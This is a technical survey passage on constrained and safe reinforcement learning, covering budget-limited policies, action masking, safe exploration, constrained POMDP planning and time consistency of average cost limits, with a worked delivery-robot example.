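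A hard budget also reduces performance only slightly when a run spends it in many small, independent amounts. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026) studies a company that spends a fixed budget on offers to a stream of customers. The policy keeps to the budget on average until it proposes an offer that the remaining money cannot cover, and then stops making offers. Its total loss over $T$ customers, compared with the best policy under the average limit, grows only about as fast as $\sqrt T$, so with a hundred times as many customers the loss per customer is about a tenth as large. But the result assumes that the budget grows in proportion to $T$, so it gives little assurance when the budget is a single collision.

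### Learning with a remaining budget

Enlarged states also work with neural networks. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent one extra input, the remaining share of its budget $B$. This share starts at 1 and falls by $c(s_t,a_t)/B$ at each step. Once it drops below zero, a fixed penalty $n$ replaces the normal reward for the rest of the run. The method changes only the environment, so it works with any standard learning algorithm.

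With an infinite penalty, this would be the hard limit itself. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the hard-limit problem as $n$ grows, but any finite penalty leaves some risks worth taking. If the owner allows no collisions, the robot gives up the fast route only when $n$ is above 300, the same threshold as for the Lagrange multiplier. If the risk were one in a million, $n$ would have to exceed six million. Penalties that large are hard to train with. In a double-pendulum balancing task, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000, probably for numerical reasons.

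Each test used five training seeds and 100 runs per policy. On a simpler pendulum task, three learning algorithms with the extra input kept every run within the budget, while their Lagrangian versions and CPO each exceeded it on some runs. In Safety Gym, a few runs still broke the limit. When Sootla and colleagues removed the extra input from the double-pendulum agent but kept the penalty, the agent became overcautious and left much of its budget unused, as the theory predicts for an agent that cannot track how much it has used. The agent on the simpler pendulum task did well without the input because all runs start from nearly the same position and have used about the same amount of budget at any given time.

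The input also lets an agent handle different budgets without retraining. An agent that trained with budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100 could then work with budgets of 40 or 80. However, the method does nothing to prevent violations during training. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), a related method called Simmer improves on this in experiments by changing the budget on a schedule during training.

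### Why a softmax policy cannot meet a limit of zero

Most networks that choose among a finite set of actions compute a score $\ell_a$ for each one and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\ell_{a'}}}.$$

The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every action keeps a positive probability. If one of them is unsafe, the policy breaks a hard limit of zero, however long it has trained. The risk can also be larger than it looks. If the network picks an unsafe action with probability one in a million at each step, the probability of at least one unsafe action in 100,000 steps is

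$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 9.5\%.$$

Further training lowers the action's probability $\pi$ more and more slowly. The agent learns from the cost only when it tries the action, which by now happens once in a million steps. The slope of $\pi$ with respect to the action's score is also $\pi(1-\pi)$, which shrinks as $\pi$ does.

The usual fix is masking, which sets the scores of forbidden actions to minus infinity before the softmax. Their probabilities become exactly zero, and the remaining ones add up to 1. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes this as a way to build human rules into both the learning process and the final decisions. Some programs use a large negative number instead of minus infinity, but if it isn't large enough, the policy can still choose a forbidden action. With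 three scores of 0 and a masked score of −10, the forbidden action has a probability of about 0.000015, so the chance of choosing it at least once in 100,000 steps is 78%. At −100,000,000, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the exponential to zero.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) proves that training with a mask is still valid policy-gradient learning. It also notes that the gradient for a masked score is zero. The network therefore gets no direct signal to avoid the forbidden action in that state, so the mask has to stay on after training.

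The designer could instead drop the randomness after training and always take the action with the highest score. This removes the one-in-a-million slips, but the unsafe action may score highest in an unfamiliar state.

A mask that removes only actions that would exceed the budget also lets a badly trained policy use up the whole budget early. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rations the budget with a stricter rule, which permits an action only if its cost is below a threshold. The controller recalculates this threshold from the remaining budget, the remaining time and the context.

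### Staying safe while learning

Building a mask requires knowing which actions are dangerous. If the designer knows the largest possible cost of every action, and one action always has zero cost, the mask can be on from the first step and the agent never exceeds its budget, even in training. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) explains that, without some extra assumption, an agent that has to discover the costs for itself can do no better than guess. If one of two unfamiliar actions causes irreparable harm and nothing distinguishes them, half of all first attempts cause that harm.

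The most common assumption is that the designer can supply a policy that is known to be strictly safe. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, build an algorithm on it that mixes each new policy with the safe one. Let $c_0$ be the known expected cost of the safe policy, $d$ the limit, and $U$ an upper confidence bound on the expected cost of the new policy. If $U$ is above $d$, the agent follows the safe policy for the whole run with probability

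$$q=\frac{U-d}{U-c_0},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad q\,c_0+(1-q)\,U=d .$$

As long as the confidence bound is correct, the expected cost of the run is at most $d$.

For the robot's single trip, the safe policy is "always slow", with $c_0=0$, and the limit is 0.01. Suppose the new policy always takes the fast route. At first the robot knows only that a collision has a cost of 1, so $U=1$ and $q=0.99$, and it tries the new policy on one run in a hundred. The bound $U$ falls as the robot learns that collisions are rare. At $U=0.05$ it takes the fast route on one run in five, and as $U$ approaches the true risk of 0.02, the mixture approaches the fair coin.

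Learning is slow at first. With the confidence intervals that Stradi and colleagues use, set so that a million runs are all safe with 95% probability, the robot needs about 80 fast trips before $U$ falls below 1. At one fast trip per hundred runs, that takes about 8,000 runs. Learning takes longer when the safe policy leaves less slack below the limit. The bound on the reward lost during learning contains a factor of $1/(d-c_0)^2$, which is 10,000 for the robot. Stradi and colleagues prove that any algorithm that keeps violations low must, in some problems, lose an amount of reward inversely proportional to the slack.

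Stradi and colleagues call their constraints hard because a cautious run cannot offset an unsafe one. With high probability, their guarantee holds for the expected cost of each run's policy, but it does not cover the actual cost of an individual run, and the learning robot will have collisions. If the owner allowed no collisions, $d$ and $c_0$ would both be zero, and $q$ would equal 1 for every positive $U$. The robot would always take the slow route and learn nothing about the fast one.

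The formula also needs a known ceiling on the harm one run can do. *Learning When Not to Learn* identifies this ceiling and a known amount of slack as the two assumptions that most methods of this kind rely on. If the harm from a collision could be 100 instead of 1, the robot could try the new policy on only one run in 10,000 at the start.

If a strictly safe policy exists but is unknown, the agent must first find it, and some violations are unavoidable. A second algorithm by Stradi and colleagues finds one in a number of runs that does not depend on the length of training, so the total violation stays bounded. However, the bound grows with the fourth power of the inverse slack, which for the robot is a factor of 100 million. Two other papers also differ in whether they assume a known safe policy. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows only a known safe policy while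 estimating the slack, and achieves zero violation with high probability. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) assumes only that some safe policy exists, and bounds the total violation during exploration instead of preventing it.

An agent can also learn about a dangerous action without trying it, if its cost is related to the costs of safer ones. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that the cost of an action is a linear function of known features, such as a vehicle's speed. Trials at low speed then help the agent estimate the cost of higher speeds. The agent may take an action only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the limit, and the set of permissible actions grows as the bounds tighten. With high probability, every action it takes during learning has a true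 cost below the limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a looser form of this idea, assuming known bounds on how abruptly the dynamics, the reward and the cost can change.

The method of Amani and colleagues also needs a known safe action in every state. If the agent doesn't know how far below the limit that action is, it must first repeat the action to measure the gap. For a gap of 0.1 and a million runs, this takes about 22,000 to 88,000 repetitions. Amani and colleagues consider the assumption of a known safe action realistic where a company already uses a cautious strategy. The assumption is harder to satisfy for a car at speed, which can reach states where neither braking nor steering will prevent a collision.

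## What does hidden state do to an average limit?

An average limit means the same thing whether or not the agent can see the state. But an agent that cannot see the state cannot tell which occasions are dangerous, so it earns less reward within the same limit. The best policy is also much harder to find.

Suppose the delivery robot gets a sensor that reports "icy" or "dry" and is right 80% of the time on either kind of road. It reports "icy" on 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of days, and the road is icy on half of those days.

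| Reading | Share of days | Belief that the road is icy | Risk of the fast route that day | Added to overall risk by always going fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dry" | 68% | 0.059 | 0.0059 | 0.004 |
| "icy" | 32% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.016 |

The fast route earns an extra 6 on any day, so the robot should prioritise the least risky days for it. Going fast after every "dry" reading uses 0.004 of the permitted average risk of 0.01. The remaining 0.006 lets it go fast after 0.006/0.016 = 37.5% of "icy" readings, although the risk on those days is five times the limit. The robot then takes the fast route on 80% of all days and earns 4 + 6 × 0.8 = 8.8. It would earn 7 without a sensor and 9.4 with a perfect one.

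If the sensor is right with probability $\alpha$, between 0.5 and 1, the same calculation gives a best reward of $11.8-2.4/\alpha$. Improving the sensor helps most when its accuracy is low. Raising the accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.8 to the best reward, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds less than 0.3.

The sensor is worth 1.8 per trip under the limit. Without the limit it would be worth nothing, because the robot would take the fast route every day and earn 10 whatever the reading.

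### Beliefs as states

The agent can always compute its own belief, so the belief can serve as the visible state of a new CMDP. The reward and cost of an action become averages over the hidden states:

$$r(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a),\qquad c(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a).$$

After action $a$, the agent receives observation $o$ with probability

$$\mathbb P(o\mid b,a)=\sum_{s,s'}Z(o\mid s',a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s),$$

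and Bayes' rule then gives the next belief. Whole histories can serve as states in the same way. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues show that every policy has the same expected reward and cost in the history version as in the original problem. They add that if any policy meets the limit, an optimal one exists.

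There are countably many possible histories, so Feinberg and Shwartz's bound on randomisation applies. Under a single limit, some optimal policy randomises after only one history. The robot randomises only after an "icy" reading.

The difficulty is the number of states. Suppose the ice stays as it is all day and the robot takes many readings with independent errors. The odds of ice start at 1 to 4. Each "icy" reading multiplies them by 4 and each "dry" reading divides them by 4, so every difference between the two counts gives a different belief, and the first reading matters as much as the latest. The linear program for visible states would need infinitely many variables. Fixing the number of steps makes the number of variables finite but still large. With two actions and two observations, there are about a million histories after ten steps and about $10^{12}$ after twenty.

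One response is to run a linear program on a selection of beliefs that the agent can reach. In *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023) point out that this selection has to keep growing and the programs eventually become too large. The paper uses mixture policies instead. A mixture's expected reward and cost are linear in the probabilities of its components, so the Lagrangian loop still works. For each value of the multiplier, an ordinary solver for POMDPs (the same problems without a limit) finds a nearly optimal policy. Even if the solver is only approximate, there are bounds on how much reward is lost and how far the cost exceeds the limit.

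Kalagarla and colleagues also allow rules such as "always return to a charging station when the battery is low". A small automaton tracks whether the run still satisfies the rule, and the automaton's position becomes part of the state. The binary variable that records a first violation is the simplest case.

### When randomising helps

If the only aim is to stay safe, randomising does not help, even when the state is hidden. In *Randomness for Free*, Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010) prove this for any goal that depends only on the sequence of states, such as never entering an unsafe one. An agent can run a randomised policy by drawing a random number at each step to pick the action. It could also draw all these numbers before the start, and once they are fixed, the policy is deterministic. The probability of a safe run under the randomised policy is therefore an average over deterministic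 policies, and at least one of them does at least as well as the average.

The argument fails when the agent has to trade reward against a limit, because it then needs one policy that does well on both. The robot's best policy is equivalent to a mixture of two deterministic ones:

| Policy | Weight in the mixture | Reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast only after "dry" | 62.5% | 8.08 | 0.004 |
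| Always fast | 37.5% | 10 | 0.02 |
| The mixture | | 8.8 | 0.01 |

One component has a lower risk than the mixture and the other has a higher reward, but neither improves on both. The best deterministic policy within the limit earns 8.08, so randomising adds 0.72. It added 3 when the robot had no sensor. Randomising adds less here because the sensor readings already vary the route from day to day.

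The result of Chatterjee and colleagues also assumes that the agent remembers its whole history. Suppose a robot with no memory has to turn left at one junction and right at the next, and the junctions look identical. Any deterministic policy turns the same way twice and fails. A policy that tosses a fair coin at each junction succeeds a quarter of the time. An agent with limited memory may therefore need to randomise even without a safety limit.

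### Planning over a fixed number of steps

Hidden state makes planning hard even without a limit. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) proves that if the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best reward unless P = NP. *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009) reports that finding the best policy that uses the whole history is PSPACE-complete, so researchers believe it is harder than any problem in NP.

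A POMDP without a limit is easy to solve when the number of steps is a small constant, because a computer can list every history and work backwards. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (Khonji, Jasour and Williams, 2019) proves that adding a limit makes the problem NP-hard for deterministic policies, even with only two steps and a visible state.

Their proof again uses the knapsack problem. Suppose the robot learns which of $n$ customers has called, then either makes the delivery or stays at home. Each customer brings a different reward and risk. A deterministic policy is a list of customers to serve. Their risks, weighted by how likely each customer is to call, must add up to no more than the limit, so choosing the most rewarding list is a knapsack problem.

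Khonji and colleagues write the general problem as an integer program. Let $q$ be a sequence of actions and observations that ends in an action, and let $x_q$ equal 1 if the plan takes that action after the earlier part of the sequence, and 0 otherwise. The program is

$$\max_x\;\sum_q u_q x_q\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_q r_q x_q\le d,\qquad x_q\in\{0,1\},$$

with extra conditions that allow at most one action after each history and include an action only if the plan includes all the actions before it. The coefficient $u_q$ is the expected reward of the last action times the probability of the observations in $q$, and $r_q$ is the corresponding risk. Neither depends on the plan, so both can be computed in advance. For the robot, going fast after "dry" has $u=6.8$ and $r=0.004$, and going slowly after "icy" has $u=1.28$ and $r=0$. Together they give the 8.08 of the best deterministic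 policy.

If the policy may randomise, the variables can be probabilities instead of yes-or-no choices. With slightly different conditions, the problem becomes a linear program of about the same size, which standard software solves quickly when the number of steps is a small constant. The NP-hardness therefore comes from combining a limit with a ban on randomising.

Like McMahan's scheme for deterministic policies, the approximation scheme of Khonji and colleagues looks for the least risky plan that earns a given reward, and rounds the rewards but not the risks. The resulting plan never exceeds the limit and earns at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the best deterministic reward. The running time grows roughly as $n^3/\epsilon$, where $n$ is now the number of sequences. The scheme can easily handle three steps with two actions and two observations, which give 42 sequences, but not five steps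 with five actions and ten observations, which give about 32 million.

Khonji and colleagues argue that short plans are still useful, because a self-driving car may need to plan only about ten seconds ahead. *Approximability and efficient algorithms for constrained fixed-horizon POMDPs with durative actions* (Khonji, 2023) extends the approach to actions of different durations.

### Searching over beliefs with a neural network

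Planners for longer problems don't provide the guarantee. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) combines a neural network with a tree search over possible future beliefs. The network takes a summary of the current belief and estimates the future reward, which actions look promising, and the probability of a failure before the run ends. The search picks the best action whose estimated failure probability is below a threshold.

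If an action has an immediate failure probability $p$ and the network predicts a later failure with probability $p'$, the planner combines them as $p+(1-p)p'$. This treats the two failures as independent, which is wrong when one hidden hazard causes both. Suppose ice always caused a collision and the robot made two fast trips on the same road. The true risk would be 0.2, but the formula gives 0.36, which errs on the side of caution. The planner can also discount later failures, which errs toward underestimating the risk.

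The threshold starts at the designer's limit $\Delta_0$. During the search, it rises by $\eta(1-\Delta_0)$ whenever an estimate exceeds it and otherwise falls by $\eta\Delta_0$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For a limit of 0.01, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall. The planner never applies a threshold below the limit, and it always applies one high enough to leave at least one action available, so it can permit actions whose estimated risk is above the limit.

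Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three tasks, with 100 runs each. In LightDark, an agent has to stop near a target but can locate itself accurately only near a light some distance away, so it has to detour to the light to find out where it is. The other two tasks are steering an aircraft clear of another aircraft and injecting carbon dioxide underground without letting it leak.

| Task | Limit | Failures, adaptive threshold | Reward, adaptive threshold | Failures, fixed threshold | Reward, fixed threshold |
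|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 0.01 | 0.01 | 13.07 | 0.66 | 27.47 |
| Aircraft | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.74 | 0.03 | −1.00 |
| Carbon storage | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.62 | 0.69 | 6.18 |

A threshold that never rises above the limit led to many more failures, which seems odd. This is probably partly because a fixed threshold sometimes rules out every action. When it does, the planner's selection formula scores all of them as zero, so the risk estimates no longer influence the choice.

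At every penalty tested on LightDark, ConstrainedZero also had a better combination of reward and safety than an otherwise identical planner that subtracts a penalty for failures. These results are encouraging, but 100 runs are too few to confirm a risk of 0.01. A planner with a true risk of 0.03 would fail at most once in about one in five batches of 100 runs.

### Learning with a short memory

ConstrainedZero needs a simulator of the world to update its beliefs. Zaccaria and colleagues study an agent that learns from experience and remembers only a window of its $l$ most recent actions and $l+1$ most recent observations. Each window becomes a state in a CMDP with finitely many states, and the agent learns a policy for that CMDP with a primal-dual method.

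The window has a belief of its own, $b^g$, which is what the agent would believe if the run had started at the beginning of the window. The belief $b^h$ based on the whole history may differ. Zaccaria and colleagues assume that such differences fade, a property known as filter stability. For some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, whenever two histories $h$ and $h'$ continue with the same action $a$ and observation $o$,

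$$\big\|b^{h,a,o}-b^{h',a,o}\big\|\le(1-\kappa)\,\big\|b^{h}-b^{h'}\big\|.$$

The distance between two beliefs is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. For a road that is either icy or dry, this is the absolute difference between the two probabilities of ice. After $l$ shared steps, the distance between the beliefs is at most $(1-\kappa)^l$.

This bounds the error in the expected reward and cost, if both lie between 0 and 1 at each step. In a single step, using the wrong belief changes the expected reward or cost by at most $2(1-\kappa)^l$. It also changes the probabilities of the next observation, which affects everything that follows, and future totals can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. The two effects together come to at most $2(1-\kappa)^l/(1-\gamma)$ per step. Adding these errors up over the run, with discounting, gives

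$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The reward and cost of any policy that uses only the window differ by at most $\delta(l)$ between the window CMDP and the real problem. For every policy that uses the whole history, some window policy also comes within $\delta(l)$ of its reward and cost. The proof divides the visits to each action by all the visits to the window, the same step that recovers a policy from the linear program.

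A policy could still meet the limit $d$ in the window CMDP and exceed it in reality. The designer can prevent this by training with a tighter limit, $d_g=d-\delta(l)$. Some policy must then be strictly safe even under the tighter limit. If the real problem has a policy with slack $\xi$, the tightening uses up $\delta(l)$ of that slack and the window's error may use up another $\delta(l)$. The condition is therefore

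$$\xi>2\,\delta(l),$$

and the slack that remains is $\xi_g=\xi-2\delta(l)$. The reward lost by solving the window CMDP instead of the real problem is then at most $\delta(l)+2\delta(l)/((1-\gamma)\,\xi_g)$.

The main theorem covers the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ from $K$ rounds of training. Let $\delta_{\text{est}}$ be the error in the agent's estimates of each policy's value, and write $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0. Leaving out constants that depend on $\gamma$, the bounds on the expected averages are

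$$\frac1K\sum_{k}\big(P^*-R(\pi_k)\big)\;\lesssim\;\delta(l)+\frac{\delta_{\text{est}}+[d-d_g+\delta(l)]_+}{\xi_g}+\frac{\sqrt{\log|A|}}{\xi_g\sqrt K},$$

$$\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k}\big(C(\pi_k)-d\big)\Big]_+\;\lesssim\;[d_g-d+\delta(l)]_+ +\delta_{\text{est}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log|A|}{K}},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $P^*$ is the best reward of any policy within the limit, including those that use the whole history. With the tightened limit, the first term of the second bound is zero. What remains comes from estimation and from stopping after finitely many rounds.

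Zaccaria and colleagues describe this as the first finite-time guarantee to bound both lost reward and excess cost for an agent that learns under hidden state. Like the classic primal-dual guarantees, it covers only the average over rounds.

More data cannot remove the error caused by forgetting observations from before the window. For a fixed window length, the number of samples needed grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the additional error allowed. This estimate also assumes that every policy keeps exploring enough, which the algorithm doesn't ensure.

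### How long does the window have to be?

Suppose the robot makes an endless series of trips with a discount factor of 0.9, its rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the limit on its expected discounted cost is 0.01. Let $\kappa=0.5$, so that each step at least halves the difference between beliefs. Then $\delta(l)=200/2^l$. The slack $\xi$ cannot exceed the limit, so the condition $\xi>2\delta(l)$ requires $400/2^l<0.01$, or $2^l>40{,}000$. The window must therefore have at least 16 steps.

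The table assumes that the slow route has zero cost, which gives the largest possible slack. It counts the full windows for two actions and two observations.

| Window length $l$ | Error $\delta(l)$ | Tightened limit | Bound on lost reward | Number of full windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 | none possible | none | 512 |
| 10 | 0.195 | none possible | none | 2.1 million |
| 15 | 0.0061 | condition fails | none | 2.1 billion |
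| 16 | 0.0031 | 0.0069 | 15.7 | 8.6 billion |
| 19 | 0.0004 | 0.0096 | 0.83 | 550 billion |

Even at 16 steps, the bound on lost reward is useless because it exceeds 10, the most any policy can earn in total. The bound falls below 1 only at 19 steps. The algorithm also updates its policy for every window in every round. With 16 steps and exact estimates, the theorem guarantees an average excess of at most 0.001 only after about 65 billion rounds.

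These are worst-case figures, and Zaccaria and colleagues found much shorter windows useful in practice. They tested an agent that had to reach a goal on a grid of 49 cells while limiting its visits to unsafe cells. Its moves went as intended with probability 0.7 and were otherwise random. It received one of five signals, such as "edge" or "near hazard", instead of its position, and a tenth of these signals were random. The limit on expected discounted cost was 0.692.

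For comparison, they computed nearly optimal policies with SARSOP, a POMDP solver that tracks the full belief. The last three rows show averages over the policies from 10,000 rounds of training with exact evaluation.

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Visible position, best within the limit | 4.16 | 0.692 |
| Full belief, nearly best within the limit | 3.43 | 0.684 |
| Full belief, no limit | 3.90 | 1.302 |
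| Window of length 0 | 1.60 | 1.374 |
| Window of length 2 | 2.75 | 1.023 |
| Window of length 4 | 3.33 | 0.929 |

Hiding the position reduces the best reward by 18%. The SARSOP policy within the limit tends to move towards the edge of the grid instead of through the central corridor, because it is uncertain which cells are near. A window of length 4 recovers most of the reward possible with the full belief, but still exceeds the limit by 34%.

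Zaccaria and colleagues did not tighten the limit in this test because they could not calculate the margin without knowing $\kappa$, which a designer usually would not know either. In a separate test with a window of length 3, arbitrary margins lowered both cost and reward. The step sizes from the theorem also reduced the violation, but the reward then improved much more slowly.

### When the distant past keeps mattering

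Filter stability holds if the state changes unpredictably enough compared with how much each observation reveals. Suppose the robot takes one reading a day with its 80% sensor. If the probability of ice is 0.41 after an icy day and 0.15 after a dry one, then $\kappa$ is about 0.5 and each reading quickly loses its relevance.

Suppose instead that the weather is more persistent, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. One robot has had a single "dry" reading and gives ice a probability of 0.059. Another has had a long series of "dry" readings and gives it 0.032. An "icy" reading the next day raises these probabilities to 0.373 and 0.344, so the gap grows from 0.027 to 0.029 and the condition fails. The failure is harmless here because the gap always shrinks over two steps. Zaccaria and colleagues note that their results extend to a condition over several steps.

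If the state never changes, no short window of readings is enough. Suppose the road stays icy and the robot has had twenty "icy" readings, followed by three mistaken "dry" ones. The whole history makes ice almost certain, so the fast route has a risk of about 0.1. A robot that uses only the last three readings calculates a 0.004 probability of ice and a risk of 0.0004. On an icy road, three readings in a row are all wrong with probability 0.008, so a robot that takes many readings will eventually make this mistake.

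The same problem arises when crucial information appears only once. If a sign at the depot shows which bridge is closed, a robot with a window of 16 steps has lost that information by the seventeenth step after leaving. A robot that carries its full belief forward still has the information, but it needs an accurate model of the world to compute that belief.

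## Can a policy within its limit on average knowingly exceed it on some runs?

A policy can knowingly exceed its limit on some runs, because an average limit constrains only the risk calculated at the start of a run, before the agent has observed anything. The delivery robot with the 80% sensor takes the fast route after 37.5% of "icy" readings, so its risk after such a reading is 0.375 × 0.05 = 0.01875, almost twice the limit of 0.01. The robot can calculate this risk and could always take the slow route after an "icy" reading. It sometimes takes the fast route because its risk after a "dry" reading is only 0.0059, which brings the average, weighted by how often each reading occurs, to 0.01.

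Ho and colleagues use the term stochastic self-destruction for a policy that stays within its cost limit on average but knowingly exceeds it on some runs. In their cave example, driving through a rocky tunnel costs the rover 10 in wheel damage, and its expected cost must not exceed 5. The rover heads for tunnel A, which is rocky with probability 0.5, and takes a reading. It can then go on or switch to tunnel B. After a "rocky" reading, tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.8, so going on has an expected cost of 0.8 × 10 = 8. After a "not rocky" reading, the expected cost is 2. Each reading comes up half the time, so a rover that always goes on has an average cost of exactly 5. This policy earns 12, more than any other within the limit, but on half of all runs it takes the rover into a tunnel with an expected cost of 8 when a lower-cost choice is available.

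Banning randomisation wouldn't help, because the rover's optimal policy is already deterministic. Under a limit of 0.02, the delivery robot wouldn't randomise either. It would take the fast route every day, and its risk after an "icy" reading would be 0.05.

### Why replanning changes the policy

Suppose the rover plans again after a "rocky" reading, with the same limit of 5. Going on would now exceed that limit, at 8, so the new plan switches to tunnel B. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time-consistent if, at every stage, the rest of it is still optimal given the history so far. The rover's original policy is not time-consistent, because going on is no longer optimal after the "rocky" reading.

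Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, show that the original policy does stay optimal midway, but for a different limit. If no cost has arisen yet, this residual limit after a history $h$ is

$$d_h=\frac{d-\sum_{h'\neq h}\mathbb P(h')\,C(h')}{\mathbb P(h)},$$

where $h'$ runs over the other histories the agent might have had by then, and $C(h')$ is the policy's expected cost after each. For the rover after a "rocky" reading it is (5 − 0.5 × 2)/0.5 = 8. For the robot after an "icy" reading it is (0.01 − 0.004)/0.32 = 0.01875.

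The residual limit can be too strict or too lax. Chong and colleagues discuss a 1996 example by Moshe Haviv in which an agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. Half of all runs get stuck in a region where the agent spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever it does. On the other runs, it can earn 20 per step with 10% of its time in bad states, or 10 per step with less. The first option would bring the average across all runs to 15%, so the agent must choose the second, even though these runs can no longer end up in the bad region.

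Their own example supports the opposite conclusion. Someone wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average, and has a small chance of winning a lottery. Without a win, they live carefully and are broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is 1%, the residual limit for a winner is 0.3 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.2. A share of time cannot exceed 1, so this limit does not constrain a winner, and the optimal policy is to squander the prize.

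Replanning with the full limit each time can also break the average limit. Suppose the robot without a sensor makes ten trips under a total limit of 0.1 expected collisions. It plans to take the fast route on the first five trips, which would use up the limit. But before every trip it makes a new plan with the full limit, and each plan starts with a fast trip. The robot therefore takes the fast route all ten times, with 0.2 expected collisions in total.

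An agent can avoid both kinds of inconsistency by keeping account of its allowance, as Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022) show in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*. The allowance starts at the limit and becomes part of the state. At each step the policy sets a new allowance for every possible outcome, and these must average out to the old one. At the end of every run, the actual cost must be within the final allowance. (*Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) had restored consistency by using the whole probability distribution of the state, which is usually too large to compute with.)

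For the robot, the sensor reading splits the allowance of 0.01 into 0.0059 for "dry" and 0.01875 for "icy". The coin then splits 0.01875 into 0.05 for the fast route and 0 for the slow one, and the drive splits 0.05 into 1 for a collision and 0 for a safe arrival. Under an average limit, the agent may therefore raise its own allowance after bad news as long as it lowers it after good news.

### Before the coin or after it

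A stricter rule would stop the allowance from rising above the limit. Its effect depends on the moment at which it applies.

| When the limit of 0.01 applies | Fast after "dry" | Fast after "icy" | Reward | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | always | 37.5% | 8.80 | 0.0100 |
| After the reading, before the coin | always | 20% | 8.46 | 0.0072 |
| After the coin | always | never | 8.08 | 0.0040 |

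If the limit applies after the reading, the robot may respond to an "icy" reading by flipping a biased coin that selects the fast route with probability 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. Its risk is 0.01 before the flip but rises to 0.05 if the coin selects the fast route. A limit that also applies after the flip therefore rules out using the coin, and the robot can do no better than the best deterministic policy.

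*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) makes a similar distinction for robots that plan with beliefs. If a limit applies to the belief a robot predicts before its next observation, the belief after that observation meets the limit only on average. The paper's planner therefore requires that, with probability one, every belief the robot reaches is safe enough.

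### The recursive limit

Ho and colleagues use a limit that applies after the coin. After every history the policy can reach, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must be within the original limit. With $c(b_t,a_t)$ for the expected cost of the chosen action under the current belief, the remaining allowance follows the rule

$$d_0=d,\qquad d_{t+1}=\frac{d_t-c(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

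and the expected future cost must never exceed $d_t$. An observation cannot change this allowance. Only the agent's own actions reduce it, and the division by $\gamma$ just puts later costs on the same scale as earlier ones. Leaving out the discount, the fast route after an "icy" reading would take the robot's allowance from 0.01 to −0.04, which the limit forbids.

Deterministic policies are enough under this limit, for much the same reason as under a hard limit. Suppose a permissible policy chooses randomly between two actions. The next history includes the action taken, so what follows each action must meet the limit on its own. The agent can therefore take whichever action earns more and stay within the limit.

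The recursive limit prevents only violations that the agent could foresee. The rover may enter a tunnel with a 20% chance of being rocky, for an expected cost of 2, then hit rocks and incur the full cost of 10. Its recorded cost is still 2, because the formula calculates the cost of each action from the rover's belief when it acted and never revises it.

Ho and colleagues' planner, ARCS, searches a tree in which each node holds a belief and a remaining allowance. It discards any action that would lead to a node where no policy can stay within the allowance. Ho and colleagues compared it with a planner for average limits, both with a single plan and with replanning at every step. In the table, a violation is a run on which the remaining allowance becomes negative.

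| Task | Limit | Average limit, one plan | Average limit, replanning | Recursive limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave example | 5 | 12.00 (51% violations) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | 3 | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, small | 1 | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, medium | 1 | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, large | 1 | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
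| Three tunnels | 1 | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

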